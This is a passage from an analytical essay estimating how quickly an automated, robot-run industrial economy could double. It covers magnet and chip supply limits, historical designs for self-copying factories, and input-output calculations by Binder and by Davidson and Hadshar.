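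Using robots on the assembly line would barely change the numbers above. Even if making 10 million robots a year took 800,000 people, companies could hire them. Finished plants and reducers are in short supply. Robots would shorten the lag mainly by working nights on construction sites and in suppliers' factories, which would first need more machine tools for the robots to run.

### Magnets

Denain and Rivière's tables omit the magnets inside the motors. Motors small and strong enough for a robot's joints usually need magnets made with neodymium, a rare-earth metal, and often with small amounts of scarcer rare earths that help them withstand heat. If a humanoid needs roughly 3 kg of magnets and the world makes roughly 200,000 tonnes a year, current output would be enough for about 67 million humanoids a year, over a hundred times the reducer ceiling. A billion robots a year would need fifteen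 times that output, so the quantity of magnets becomes a problem only late in the scale-up.

Politics could restrict the supply of these magnets much earlier. China makes roughly nine-tenths of them. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for several rare earths and for magnets containing them, and Musk said that month that the rules were affecting Optimus. Without Chinese magnets, Western makers would have to build their own refineries and magnet plants or use motors without rare earths. Those motors are heavier for the same force, which is a serious drawback in an arm because it has to lift its own motors. This is another reason to expect the fastest growth in China.

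### Whether chips would hold everything back

Every robot also needs a computer, and so does the AI that designs and manages the factories. Some people who expect rapid growth think the most advanced chips will be the tightest limit, but Binder doubts it. He assumes that a computer doing 10^15 operations a second could match a human brain, an estimate he takes from Joseph Carlsmith. A server with eight leading AI chips does about 30 times that and costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre. One server could therefore run about 30 robots around the clock, at about $14,000 per robot, which is about half of what Binder assumes for the body.

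But the estimate for the brain could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way. At the high end, each robot would need $1.4 million worth of servers, nearly 50 times the cost of its body, and most of a robot economy's work would go into making chips. Binder accepts that this could be a strong drag, but he doesn't expect it to last long because the cost of running AI keeps falling. Factory work may also need much less computing power than the middle estimate. Figure's demonstration robots use small networks, and a machine that loads the same part all day doesn't need all of a human's mental abilities.

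In an online discussion of Binder's calculations, a commenter argued that the problem with chips was time more than cost. He said chip making is very complex and takes years to expand, so spending far more might not speed it up enough. He thought the shortage might appear only after the economy's fourth doubling, and that overall, chips probably wouldn't prevent fast growth. Binder replied that chip plants are a small share of all physical capital, so the economy can make up for their long lead time by building more of them at once.

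If a chip plant takes three years to build and the economy doubles every year, the industry must always be building plants with seven times its present capacity, so that it has eight times as much three years later. An economy that has already settled into fast growth can afford this if chip plants are cheap relative to everything else. Cheap plants don't help in the first three years, because the only new chips come from plants that companies ordered before the boom. The lag depends on this transition, but Binder was describing the settled economy. He said he was also sceptical of a chip shortage during the transition, but that he hadn't studied it in detail and might have missed it inside a larger sector of his data.

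At his middle estimate, there would be enough chips at first. Ten million robots would need about 330,000 servers, or 2.7 million leading chips, and Nvidia already sells millions a year. But a billion new robots a year would need 270 million chips annually, far more than anyone makes. Another commenter pointed out that the difficulty is mostly with the most advanced chips, which need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, and that production of older chips would be much easier to scale up. Robots could use older chips for their sensors and motors, but their AI would run better on the advanced ones.

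Memory chips are already scarce, and supply has been slow to catch up with demand. Worldwide smartphone sales fell 16% year over year in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because of a long memory shortage and rising component prices, according to *Android ztrácí tržní podíl, iPhony naopak posilují. Apple dosáhl historického rekordu* (2026), Dotekomanie's Czech report on Counterpoint's data. Sales of cheap phones fell most, while iPhone sales rose 2%.

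Makers of robots that replace $30-an-hour workers could easily outbid makers of cheap phones for chips. They would find it harder to outbid companies running AI for office work, which needs the same chips but no body and often replaces higher-paid workers. As long as advanced chips were scarce, their owners would have reason to automate office jobs first, which would delay some robots.

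## Engineering studies of factories that copy themselves

A factory that made all its own parts, including the parts for another factory, would be much less affected by shortages of gearboxes and chips. Engineers have been designing such factories since the 1950s, mostly for deserts or the Moon. Nobody has built one, so the copying times they propose, from five weeks to two years, are calculations or targets.

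### From a proof to a proposal

In the 1940s and early 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the machine as sitting in a "sea" of spare parts with its instructions on a tape. It picks up a part, throws it back if the tape calls for a different one, and joins the right parts together until it has built a second machine. Then it copies the tape into the new machine and switches it on. Because the machine copies the tape, the tape doesn't have to describe itself. This answered a common objection that a self-copying machine would need a description of itself, which would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end.

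Von Neumann gave a rigorous proof for a more abstract version, a grid of cells that each take one of 29 states. The proof showed that a machine could copy itself, but not how fast it could do so or where the parts would come from. A robot that only inserted a fuse into an otherwise finished duplicate would also be copying itself, but that ability would not be useful.

Edward Moore (1956), in *Artificial Living Plants*, imagined a solar-powered machine on the seashore that would copy itself using magnesium from the water, nitrogen from the air and silicon from the beach. Its owners would harvest the machines for their materials, as farmers harvest cotton. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, call this the first known suggestion for a real-world use of such machines.

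Moore proposed choosing between designs by how quickly a population of the machines would double. He thought a design whose population doubled in six months or a year would be very successful, while one that grew only as fast as money at compound interest would be a poor investment. He set these figures as targets and didn't calculate how long copying would take.

He did explain why the machines should be small, or at least thin. A machine twice as long, wide and tall has eight times the mass, so it needs about eight times the energy to make a copy. It catches only four times the sunlight, so copying takes twice as long. Algae on a pond can double in less than a week, while a sequoia may take centuries.

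### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA team at the University of Santa Clara designed a factory in much more detail. A 100-tonne "seed" would land on the Moon and spend its first working year unpacking itself into a disc 120 metres across, under a roof of solar cells. It would then grow as follows:

1. **Mining.** Robots like front loaders dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory and haul it inside. Later they fill the pit with the waste.
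2. **Processing.** Chemical plants sort the soil into minerals and use hydrofluoric acid, among other methods, to extract metals and other elements.
3. **Fabrication.** A casting robot makes moulds, furnaces melt basalt, iron, aluminium or magnesium to fill them, and lasers finish the parts that need precision. A separate section makes electronics.
4. **Assembly.** Robots fetch parts from a warehouse, join them, inspect the result and install it at the factory's outer edge.
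5. **Expansion.** Paving robots melt soil into slabs to extend the floor, and every section grows at the same rate.

The team chose a factory mass of 100 tonnes and a copying time of one year before doing the calculations. They picked 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could land roughly that much, and partly because some equipment doesn't shrink well. The smallest practical acid plant, for instance, weighs about a tonne. The one-year copying time was a "strawman", or trial figure. They then estimated how heavy each section would have to be to make 100 tonnes of the factory's own components in a year. The total came to between 63 and 146 tonnes, a range that includes 100, so they considered the design at least tentatively feasible.

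This is a loose check. The factory, making 100 tonnes a year, could reproduce its own weight in under eight months if it needed only 63 tonnes of equipment, or in about a year and a half if it needed 146 tonnes. Their estimate for the fabrication section alone ranges from 0.14 to 20 tonnes. They stressed that the figures were crude and that the design was a proof of principle.

The year is also a working year, equal to two calendar years in the team's growth table, presumably because a solar-powered factory would be idle during the lunar night. A factory on Earth with a power line wouldn't have that downtime.

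If each factory works only on its own copy, the number of factories doubles every working year. If all of them work together on each new factory, *N* factories finish the next one in 1/*N* of a working year, and their number multiplies by about 2.7 each working year, doubling every eight working months. After ten working years there would be 512 factories in the first case and about 12,000 in the second. The team's claim that one seed could match humanity's whole industrial output in 18 years assumes the faster rate and counts working years, which their table converts to 36 calendar years.

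Other space planners were more optimistic. A lunar plan in the *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) has a mining installation copy itself and then double six more times in under two years, or once every four months.

### Closure and the last few per cent

Engineers use "closure" to mean the share of its own parts and materials that a self-copying factory can make. The NASA team looked at several kinds. Materials closure means the factory can extract every element it contains, parts closure means it can make every component, and information closure means it can direct all the work itself. The factory must also make enough of each item, and make it quickly enough.

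Filling one gap usually creates others. If the factory can't make a certain valve, the designers add a machine that makes valves, but the factory must then make that machine's parts too. The team showed that this process ends only if each part adds, on average, less than one new kind of part to the list. If the first design has 1,000 kinds of part and each adds half a new kind on average, the list grows to 2,000. If each adds 0.9, it grows to 10,000, and if each adds one, it never stops growing.

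Materials pose a similar problem, because industry uses small amounts of many rare elements. The team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to get every element in one tonne of product, for three different mixes of materials. The last column gives the amount for a 100-tonne copy of the factory.

| Mix of materials | Elements | Soil per tonne of product | Soil per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
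| The team's lean lunar design | 18 | 45 tonnes | 4,500 tonnes |
| Average American use in 1968, without fuel | 28 | 1,631 tonnes | 163,100 tonnes |
| A fuller list of American materials, 1972–1976 | 84 | 2,984 tonnes | 298,400 tonnes |

For all three mixes, the factory gets more than 90% of the mass it needs from 2 to 14 tonnes of soil per tonne of product. The rest takes 10 to 1,000 times as much digging. The team concluded that it might be cheaper to make 90% to 95% of the factory on the Moon and ship the rest from Earth.

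They called the parts shipped from Earth "vitamin parts". Earlier studies of space manufacturing had found that 4% to 10% of the mass would have to come from Earth, including microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. These parts are light, but making them takes long chains of equipment. A chip plant needs very pure silicon, clean rooms and lithography machines to print the circuits. Those machines contain thousands of precise parts that nothing else in the factory requires.

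If 4% of a 100-tonne factory has to come from outside, each copy needs 4 tonnes of imports, and the imports have to grow as fast as the number of factories. Going from one factory to 1,024 takes ten doublings and about 4,100 tonnes of imports. Ten more doublings require more than 4 million tonnes.

The outside supplier may then limit how fast the factories multiply. If suppliers can ship 4,000 tonnes of vitamin parts in the first year and raise that by 30% a year, while the factories double every year, there are enough parts for about 16 years. After that, even with better robots inside them, the factories can multiply only about as fast as the supply of parts grows, doubling every 2.6 years.

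On Earth a factory can buy its vitamin parts from ordinary companies, so 96% closure would bring most of the benefit for a long time and might be enough to reach a billion robots a year. Cotra's self-sufficient AI would have to make the last 4% too, which is one reason to expect it much later. The NASA team thought complete closure was possible in principle, because the world's industry already makes all its own machines, but didn't know how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

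### A desert colony and a lunar apprenticeship

Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt tried to avoid rare elements altogether. In 1995 they proposed a colony of small robots, called auxons, that would cover a desert with solar panels. Discover's *Robot Build Thyself* describes digger robots that would scrape up an inch of soil and others that would carry it to very hot ovens, which would produce iron, aluminium and silicon. Other robots would make panels and more robots. The robots would run on a grid of electrified ceramic track, and their number would double every three to six months.

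The inspiration came from the physicist Freeman Dyson, who had suggested rock-eating desert machines in 1970. He argued that solar power was expensive because of the capital it needed, and that a machine that built more of itself would avoid this problem.

Lackner and Wendt limited themselves to the ten most common elements in desert soil, so their robots wouldn't have to process much more material than they used. They estimated a doubling time of three to six months. But Freitas and Merkle point out that Lackner and Wendt never list what the robots, ovens, heat sensors and chip plant are made of, so nobody can tell whether ten elements are enough. Lackner and Wendt's process also uses hydrogen at about 1,800°C, which leaks easily and could explode in air.

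*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) begins with a factory that can't copy itself. The first shipment to the Moon is 7.7 tonnes of excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, a solar-cell maker, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. These build a second generation of equipment that weighs 2.5 times as much for the same job, because the first alloys made on the Moon are poor, and that still needs electronics from Earth.

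Each later generation makes better materials and more of its own electronics, from 90% in the third to all of them in the sixth. Chips are the last electronics to be made locally. The fourth generation builds lithography machines using chips from Earth, and the fifth uses those machines to make its own chips. When Metzger and colleagues left out local chip making, the mass that had to be launched from Earth grew exponentially along with the industry.

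In the study's cheapest case, 12 tonnes are landed on the Moon over about 20 years, and the result is 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. In the fast case, 41 tonnes are landed, and the result is up to 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots. The runs described take about 12 years, with two years between generations, and according to the study slow robots could add another six to eight years. These figures exclude the time to develop the equipment and the cost of the people on Earth who would operate it.

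The speed of the printers matters most. The time a set of machines takes to copy itself is roughly its mass divided by the mass of parts it makes per hour. Metzger and colleagues say a 300 kg printer that makes 0.1 kg an hour and runs 70% of the time could reproduce its own mass in about three months, but those numbers give almost six. Printers sold at the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kg an hour. At that speed, one generation of machines could take as long as ten years to build the next. Metzger and colleagues suggest casting most parts in printed moulds instead.

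Small changes in the assumptions add up over many generations. Cutting the share of time with solar power from 70% to 40% reduced the final size of the industry more than tenfold. Making the robots three times slower at assembly raised the mass launched from 41 to 83 tonnes, unless the planners were willing to wait longer.

### Why small machines might be faster

The shortest copying time, about a month, is for a machine designed for use on Earth, which the engineer Carl Feynman described in a LessWrong post, *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*. His "Autofac" is a 50 kg metal shed about a metre across. It contains a two-armed robot 30 cm tall, a milling machine, a lathe, a grinder, a small oven, and attachments for winding motors and making ball bearings. Its owner would supply steel castings and rods and a package of electronics, and the Autofac would use them to build a copy of itself.

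He started from the observation that a machine shop can make any of its own parts, given steel, a machinist and time. From the weight and price of the machines, he worked out how much labour goes into them, and concluded that one machinist could build another machine shop in about a year. A professional machinist agreed. He then made three adjustments:

- The tools are a fifth of normal size, so at the same cutting speed they have a fifth as far to travel. The work takes a fifth of the time.
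- The Autofac runs around the clock, which makes it four times faster.
- It is clumsier than a person, which doubles the time.

The result is 1/5 × 1/4 × 2, or a tenth of a year, which is about five weeks.

Moore also wanted small machines, but to catch more sunlight for their weight. Feynman's point is about cutting and moving. If a tool and the part it makes both shrink to a fifth of their length, width and height, the part has 1/125 of the mass and takes a fifth of the time to make, so the small tool produces 1/25 as much metal per hour as the full-size one. Because the small tool also weighs 1/125 as much, it is five times as productive per kilogram of machinery. The same shop at full size would take half a year to copy itself, not far from the yearly doubling that Binder derives from national accounts.

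A small shop makes small parts, which most buyers don't want. Feynman proposes that Autofacs copy themselves at the smallest size and scale up only at the end, with each Autofac building a somewhat larger one. Someone who starts with 125 Autofacs, which together weigh as much as one full-size shop, will have about 4,000 after half a year, while someone who starts with the full-size shop will have two full-size shops.

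Some equipment is hard to shrink. A small machine needs electric motors that are larger relative to the machine, and small ovens lose heat faster. Feynman guesses that a steel mill has to melt at least a cubic metre at a time, so one large mill would supply steel to about 15,000 Autofacs.

Power is a bigger problem than Feynman allows for. Each Autofac uses 3 kW continuously, which he proposes to supply from windmills that the Autofacs build. Large wind turbines take very roughly 100 tonnes of steel per megawatt and run at about a third of capacity, so 3 kW of steady power needs about 0.9 tonnes of steel, 18 times the weight of the Autofac. Towers are much easier to make than lathes, and the first Autofacs could use the grid, but a group that had to build its own power supply would take far longer than five weeks to double. The billion Autofacs that Feynman imagines on Baffin Island after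 three years would use about four-fifths as much electricity as the world generates now.

Commenters on the post objected mainly to the vitamin parts. Feynman scaled his list of materials from the American economy and got, by weight, 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else, including electronics. One commenter argued that price, or the number of people needed to make each part, would be a better measure than weight. In this commenter's view, steel is cheap because it is easy to work, and most of the effort goes into the other parts. The same commenter thought that a remote-controlled Autofac had been technically possible for decades but would not make money. Feynman agreed that the other parts are worth far more per kilogram and said he expected the project to be large and take many years.

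Another commenter pointed out that the United States buys many of its electronics from China and Taiwan, so American figures understate what a self-sufficient system needs. The weight given for the Autofac's non-steel package is about a kilogram, but 8% of the 60 kg that goes into each Autofac is nearly 5 kg, so the smaller figure seems to leave out the lubricant.

A third commenter questioned why the machine should be so small and simple. Designers of lunar factories have to save weight, but a factory in Shenzhen can buy almost anything nearby. Using four sizes of screw instead of thousands, or plain steel cutting tools instead of carbide, makes each factory less efficient, so it is worthwhile only if it lets engineers automate the whole factory sooner. AI that could handle the complexity would weaken the case for simplifying, though Feynman's argument about speed would still hold.

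### The intelligence each design needs

The designs call for very different amounts of intelligence.

| Design | First unit | Time to double or copy | Where the time comes from | Who or what runs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore | One seashore machine | 6 to 12 months | A target | Fixed instructions, no harder to design than a telephone exchange |
| NASA team | 100 tonnes | 1 working year, or 2 calendar years | A trial figure, checked against estimated masses | A central computer that also handles repairs, or operators on Earth |
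| Lackner and Wendt | A colony of small robots | 3 to 6 months | Their proposal for the colony | The robots, largely without people |
| Metzger and colleagues | 7.7 tonnes | 2 years per generation | A model based on printing speed | Operators on Earth, then robots that learn by trial and error |
| Feynman | 50 kg | 5 weeks | A machinist's working time | AI with a machinist's judgement, and people for hard questions |

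The earlier designers expected to need less than human intelligence. The NASA team's control system has about 34 gigabytes of memory, less than an ordinary phone today. The team also noted that operators on Earth could run the factory, or people could live in it and help. Metzger and colleagues think that by the end of their build-up the robots need only about the learning ability of a mouse, on a scale devised by Moravec. This may be too optimistic, since running a chip plant includes working out why its yield has dropped, which a mouse can't do.

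Human-level AI would be more than enough for planning and repair decisions. It would also replace the operators on Earth, whose numbers would otherwise have to grow with the factories. It could help with closure by searching for designs that use fewer kinds of parts and fewer chemical elements. The NASA team used a step-by-step method for this design work and found it cumbersome.

It's less clear that human-level AI could do the manual work. Feynman believes the Autofac has only now become feasible, because AI can take the machinist's place. Ordinary software would do the arithmetic, keep track of the thousands of tasks and control the cutting tools. The AI would still have to clamp each part and notice when something goes wrong. The best general models still do badly at precise contact work such as clamping. Feynman suggests training the AI on books and videos about metalworking, and on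 recordings of people operating the Autofac by remote control.

AI also adds to the vitamin parts, the ones a self-copying factory has to import. Feynman's machine depends on a remote data centre, and he doesn't count its chips. At Binder's middle estimate for a robot's computing, a billion Autofacs would need far more advanced chips than the world makes. Autofacs could share chips, since much of machining is waiting for a cut to finish, but they couldn't make them.

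The NASA team proposed testing the idea on Earth in four stages. In the first, a robot builds a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy has to build another. In the second, the robot also makes useful products. In the third, it gets only metal bars, ingots and sheets, so it has to make all its own parts, including the parts for the machines that make them. In the last, it gets only ore and soil. Fanuc's robots, which assemble other robots from supplied parts, are close to the first stage. Feynman's Autofac would be close to the third, apart from its electronics. The team expected the last stage to be the hardest, because the factory would also have to make its own alloys and chemicals.

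## How fast automated industry could double, from economic data

The world's industry already makes all its own machines, although nobody has built a single factory that copies itself. Statistics on what factories own and what they produce each year therefore give a rough estimate of how fast industry could copy itself if it never ran short of workers. Davidson and Hadshar made two simple calculations of this kind for Forethought, and Binder made a much more detailed one.

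All three estimate how fast output would double once machines do all the work, but not how long it would take to reach that point. An economy could spend 20 years automating its last jobs and then double every year. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accepts that Binder has shown explosive industrial growth to be possible, but thinks Binder's analyses reveal very little about how likely it is.

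### A factory that makes factories

Imagine a factory that makes only factories. If it cost $1 billion and adds $1 billion of value a year, it can pay for a copy of itself in a year. If it adds half as much, the copy takes two years. Forethought did this sum for the whole of American manufacturing in 2022, which had $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. It added $2.6 trillion of value, meaning sales minus the cost of materials and services bought from others. Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives about two years. (Forethought's text has both amounts in billions, which must be a slip, and its summary table shows the division upside down.)

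Davidson and Hadshar then consider what the calculation leaves out. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, though companies in a hurry have done it faster. Labour makes up very roughly half the cost of producing equipment, and robots would cost money too, but automated factories could run day and night, which Davidson and Hadshar think matters more. Finally, they apply their two- to fourfold gain from AI management, which brings the doubling time to a year or less. The data alone support a doubling time of two years, so the one-year figure depends heavily on how much AI management helps.

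The factories take two years to earn back their cost. If owners reinvest continuously, so that new factories help build the next ones as in the NASA team's faster case, the doubling time falls to about 0.69 times the payback time, or 17 months. But factories also need mines, power stations and roads, which are not part of the $5.4 trillion, and counting them would lengthen the estimate.

### A robot that pays for itself

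The other calculation assumes that humanoid robots able to do any manual job, and to build more robots without human help, become available tomorrow. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot would be worth six times as much, or $240,000 a year, because it would work around the clock (a factor of three) and be better than the average worker (a factor of two). If a robot costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months.

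The factor of two for skill comes from a study in which a worker one standard deviation above average is twice as productive as an average worker. Studies of manual jobs cited elsewhere in the same paper found much smaller differences. A robot with only average skill would take ten months to pay for itself.

Davidson and Hadshar then correct for the cost of factories. The $100,000 includes only something like rent for factory space, but an industry that keeps doubling has to build new factories and recover their cost before the next doubling. If owners now spread that cost over ten years, this part of the robot's cost becomes ten times as large with a one-year doubling time and five times as large with a two-year doubling time. Davidson and Hadshar don't estimate how big this part is. The table shows how long a robot would take to earn back the higher cost if factories made up each of three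 different shares of its original cost.

| Share of the robot's cost that pays for factories | Payback time |
|---|---|
| A fifth | 1.1 years |
| Half | 1.6 years |
| All of it | 2.0 years |

Building faster also costs more. Doubling in five months would mean building new factories in weeks, by their estimate about 50 times faster than now, and they doubt that this is possible without much better technology. They think both problems become minor at a doubling time of about two years, so they raise the estimate to one or two years. They then lower it to about a year or less, because half the cost of making a robot may be human cognitive work that AI could do cheaply.

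Both calculations give a doubling time of a year or less, consistent with the main text's "order of a year" and the "about once per year" in the version Forethought posted to an online forum. The appendix's "few years" is harder to explain, because it comes just after a list of reasons to expect a shorter time, such as help from people and existing factories. The most likely explanation is the last item on the list, the record of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, whose numbers doubled about every two years. The next appendix gives one year again.

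Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on the robot calculation, with good reason. A robot is worth $240,000 a year only because people earn $40,000, so the calculation shows how soon its owner would get the money back, not how soon robots could make another robot. Robots would also need equipment to work with, and American manufacturing has about $400,000 of buildings and equipment for each of its roughly 13 million workers, four times the price of the robot.

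### Binder's industry-by-industry calculation

Binder avoids this problem by counting all the equipment. His method, set out in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), has four steps:

1. Start from the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record how much each of 398 industries buys from every other per dollar of its own output.
2. Add the buildings and equipment that each industry needs per dollar of yearly output, and the rate at which they wear out. Equipment typically loses 10% to 20% of its value a year and buildings 2% to 4%. Binder includes public roads, water systems and power plants.
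3. Replace every worker with machines. A $30,000 robot body does the work of about four people because it never goes home, and a $425,000 server does the thinking for about 130.
4. Assume that industry reinvests everything it makes. Then find the mix of industries that lets them all grow at the same rate, as fast as possible. That rate is the maximum growth rate, also called the von Neumann growth rate.

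A hypothetical economy that produces only machines for making more machines illustrates the last step, calculating the doubling time. Of every $100 of yearly output, $50 goes on materials and other inputs and $5 replaces worn-out machines, leaving $45 for new machines. If it takes $80 worth of machines to produce $100 a year, the stock can grow at a rate of 45/80, or 0.56 a year. With continuous reinvestment, it doubles in 0.69/0.56 = 1.23 years, or about 15 months.

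With many industries, the same calculation becomes (*I* − *A* − *D*)*x* = *gBx*, where *x* lists each industry's output and *I* is the identity matrix. Per dollar of output, *A* gives the inputs used up, *D* the replacement of worn-out capital, and *B* the capital required. The maximum growth rate is the largest *g* that solves the equation, and the corresponding *x* is the ideal mix of output.

How fast automated industry could double depends on how heavily its plants are used, because a steel mill that runs twice the hours needs twice the ore but no extra machinery. Binder took the possible increases in use from official surveys of plant capacity.

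| How plants run | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Doubling time if robots and computing cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.56 | 15 months | 25 months |
| At full capacity within present shifts | 0.72 | 12 months | 20 months |
| As in an emergency, staffed day and night | 0.79 | 10.5 months | 18 months |
| Every hour of the week | 1.26 | 7 months | 12 months |

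He expects an automated economy to fall between the last two rows, because robots could do maintenance quickly but machines would still have to cool and cutting tools would still wear out.

The ideal mix is very different from today's economy. Construction makes up 20% of output, compared with 5% today, and machinery 17%, compared with 1%. Robots make up only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%. These rates don't include the time it would take to shift to this mix.

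According to the table in Binder's August article, five doublings would take 4.4 years at his central costs for robots and chips and 7.5 years at ten times those costs, with plants running as in an emergency. This seems to conflict with his statement that even a tenfold rise in these costs would not change the growth rate significantly. Costs that high are plausible because his estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way.

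Construction delays slow growth less than their full length would suggest, because builders spend the money gradually. A factory that takes six months to build ties up the average dollar for only about three months. If money is tied up for an average of about one month for equipment and three months for buildings, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.70. If the average for buildings is two years, which corresponds to about four years of construction, the growth rate falls to 0.48, and output doubles in 17 months instead of the 10.5 months it would take with no delay. As with chip plants, these figures apply to an economy that is already growing fast and leave out the wait for the first new plants.

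Binder also repeated the calculation for 18 rich countries, assuming free labour and plants running as they do now. After he excluded Ireland and Britain for faulty data, the doubling times ranged from about a year in France and Finland to 1.8 years in Germany. He couldn't find reliable data for China, where most humanoid robots come from, but he expects somewhat faster doubling there because Chinese industry uses more labour for each machine.

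### Using cheaper methods

Factories designed for human workers at human wages are a poor model for a robot economy, so in a later part of the series Binder let industries switch to other existing or historical production methods. This raises his central estimate of the growth rate to between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The table shows how the estimate builds up, assuming construction is as fast as in the best current projects.

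| Change to production | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No offices, driver's cabs, payroll departments or other things that exist for human staff | 0.88 | 9 months |
| The above, plus better management, shorter-lived equipment and more robot labour per machine | 1.28 to 1.41 | 6 months |
| No things for human staff, plus older methods for the goods that are easiest to compare | 1.12 | 7 months |
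| Older methods for all comparable goods, plus better management and shorter-lived equipment | 1.69 to 1.84 | 5 months |

Shorter-lived equipment helps industry double faster. If the economy doubles every year, it grows about a billionfold over the life of a machine that lasts 30 years, so for almost all that time the machine's output is negligible relative to the economy. It's better to build cheaper machines that last a few years and use the savings to build more of them.

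The older production methods come from American tables going back to 1947. A steel mill of that time might have employed fifty workers where a modern one employs five, but it needed less machinery per tonne. Using more labour and less machinery would be an advantage if robots were cheap, though it was a disadvantage when workers were expensive. The maximum growth rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947 because companies replaced workers with equipment.

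Some of these gains are uncertain. Binder could compare only 97 of the 398 industries across the years. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, estimated the limits on how cheap and short-lived each kind of equipment could be, and no measurements support those estimates. Binder is most confident in the gain from removing what only human staff need, which gives a doubling time of nine months.

Binder also expects much less than Forethought from better management. He says a manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more from its inputs than the average plant, and that AI could close about a third of the gap. That would make the average plant about 12% more productive, whereas Davidson and Hadshar expect a threefold gain from running every firm as well as the best. Applied to their data, Binder's figure would shorten a two-year doubling time by only a few months.

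### How the pace would pick up

The doubling time should also shrink with experience. Forethought estimates, from published figures for other industries, that the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings of the robot stock.

| Sector | Doublings of production that halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 |
| Robots (ARK Invest) | 1 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 |
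| Whole economy | 3 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 |

The figures are not all based on the same measure. Those for agriculture, chips and the whole economy come from one study, which for agriculture measured cumulative research spending rather than units made. To apply these figures to robots, Davidson and Hadshar assume that robot research doubles whenever the number of robots does, since more robots provide more data and more chances to experiment.

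If the first doubling takes a year and the pace doubles after every third doubling, any number of doublings fits into six years. In practice something must limit the growth, and Davidson and Hadshar think it is energy. They calculate that 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth could power 100 trillion humanoids as efficient as human bodies, or about 12,000 for each person alive. On their middle assumption about learning, robots would be doubling every few hours by the time they reached that number.

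They don't consider a doubling time of hours a serious forecast and look to biology for a more realistic top speed. They conclude that doubling times of days or weeks are physically possible, because fruit flies can double their numbers in about a day and rats in about six weeks, and both have brains.

Construction time would slow the acceleration well before that. Binder calculates the growth rate as *g* = *a* × e^(−*gL*), where *a* is the growth rate without delays and *L* is the average wait between paying for a machine and using it. The table starts from his emergency rate of 0.79 and applies a three-month wait, the average for a factory that takes six months to build.

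| Output per dollar of machinery | Doubling time with no wait | Doubling time with a three-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 10.5 months | 12.4 months |
| 2 times as much | 5.3 months | 7.1 months |
| 8 times as much | 1.3 months | 2.8 months |
| 64 times as much | 5 days | 33 days |

At first the construction time hardly matters, and learning works almost as Forethought describes. By the last row, machines are 64 times as productive, but the economy grows only about 11 times as fast. For the economy to grow much faster, builders would have to shorten construction as well as cut costs.

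Binder looked for the limit on growth in the energy industry, which takes longer than any other to reproduce its own equipment. If the economy ran on today's solar panels, the power industry would need about 1.6 years to make up for what it took to build, and the whole economy would double in 17 months. With fossil fuels, the economy would double in about seven months. He then designed a much lighter solar power system that has to last only one year. Even including the time to build its factories, that system could double every 9 to 23 days.

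That limit covers only energy, and it assumes decades of engineering progress, including a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. Robots and chips have longer supply chains than solar panels, and Binder says their limits are harder to work out. So these speeds apply to a mature robot economy and are little guide to its first ten years.

### Where the data could mislead

All of Binder's tables measure goods in dollars, not physical quantities. This doesn't affect the growth rate if each industry makes one uniform product. If the price of steel doubled, steelmakers would appear to sell twice as much and their customers to buy twice as much, and the growth rate would come out the same. Dollar figures become a problem when one industry in the table covers very different products. The equipment data are coarser than the purchase data, with only about 70 groups, so Binder gives each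 industry the average for its group. A maker of precision gears then appears to need no more equipment per dollar of sales than any other machinery maker.

For the United States, the growth rate is 0.54 when calculated from tables with 45 industries and 0.61 when calculated from tables with 398. Binder infers that finer data would raise the rates for other countries too, because averages hide the fast-growing parts of an industry. But averages could also hide a slow part that everything else depends on, as reducers may be for robots.

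Another weakness is that the tables describe American industry, which buys much of its electronics from Asia. Binder treats the economy as closed, which means assuming that imported goods are made with American methods. If American electronics firms mostly design products that others build, the tables will understate the equipment needed to make electronics.

The estimate uses 2017 data and assumes no new technology, which probably makes it too low, as the gains from older methods suggest. Ore depletion would slow growth, but Binder finds the effect is small, lowering the growth rate by about 0.02. Over the first few doublings, copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne, and other mines a smaller increase. Copper could be a bigger problem later. The average copper content of ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% now, and a tenfold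 larger economy would push it close to 0.1%. Below that level, extraction takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy, so industry would have to use aluminium for most wiring.

Oil would run short sooner, because building five times today's stock of factories, buildings and machines would take at least 2,500 billion barrels by Binder's estimate, and about 1,500 billion remain. An economy that switched to nuclear power would double in 17 months, and one that used solar panels with four hours of battery storage would double in 18. A commenter objected that four hours of storage is far too little for reliable power, and Binder agreed, so the solar figure is too optimistic for present technology.

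The largest uncertainty is whether machines could do every task. Trammell and Korinek, economists at Stanford and the University of Virginia, agree that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automating research. Binder argues that anyone who predicts slow growth is in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. Jones and Tonetti (2026) consider that possibility in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They find that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster at their tasks than people have at theirs. In their account, growth comes largely from moving tasks from people to machines, and the tasks people still do are weak links that limit the gains from automating the rest.

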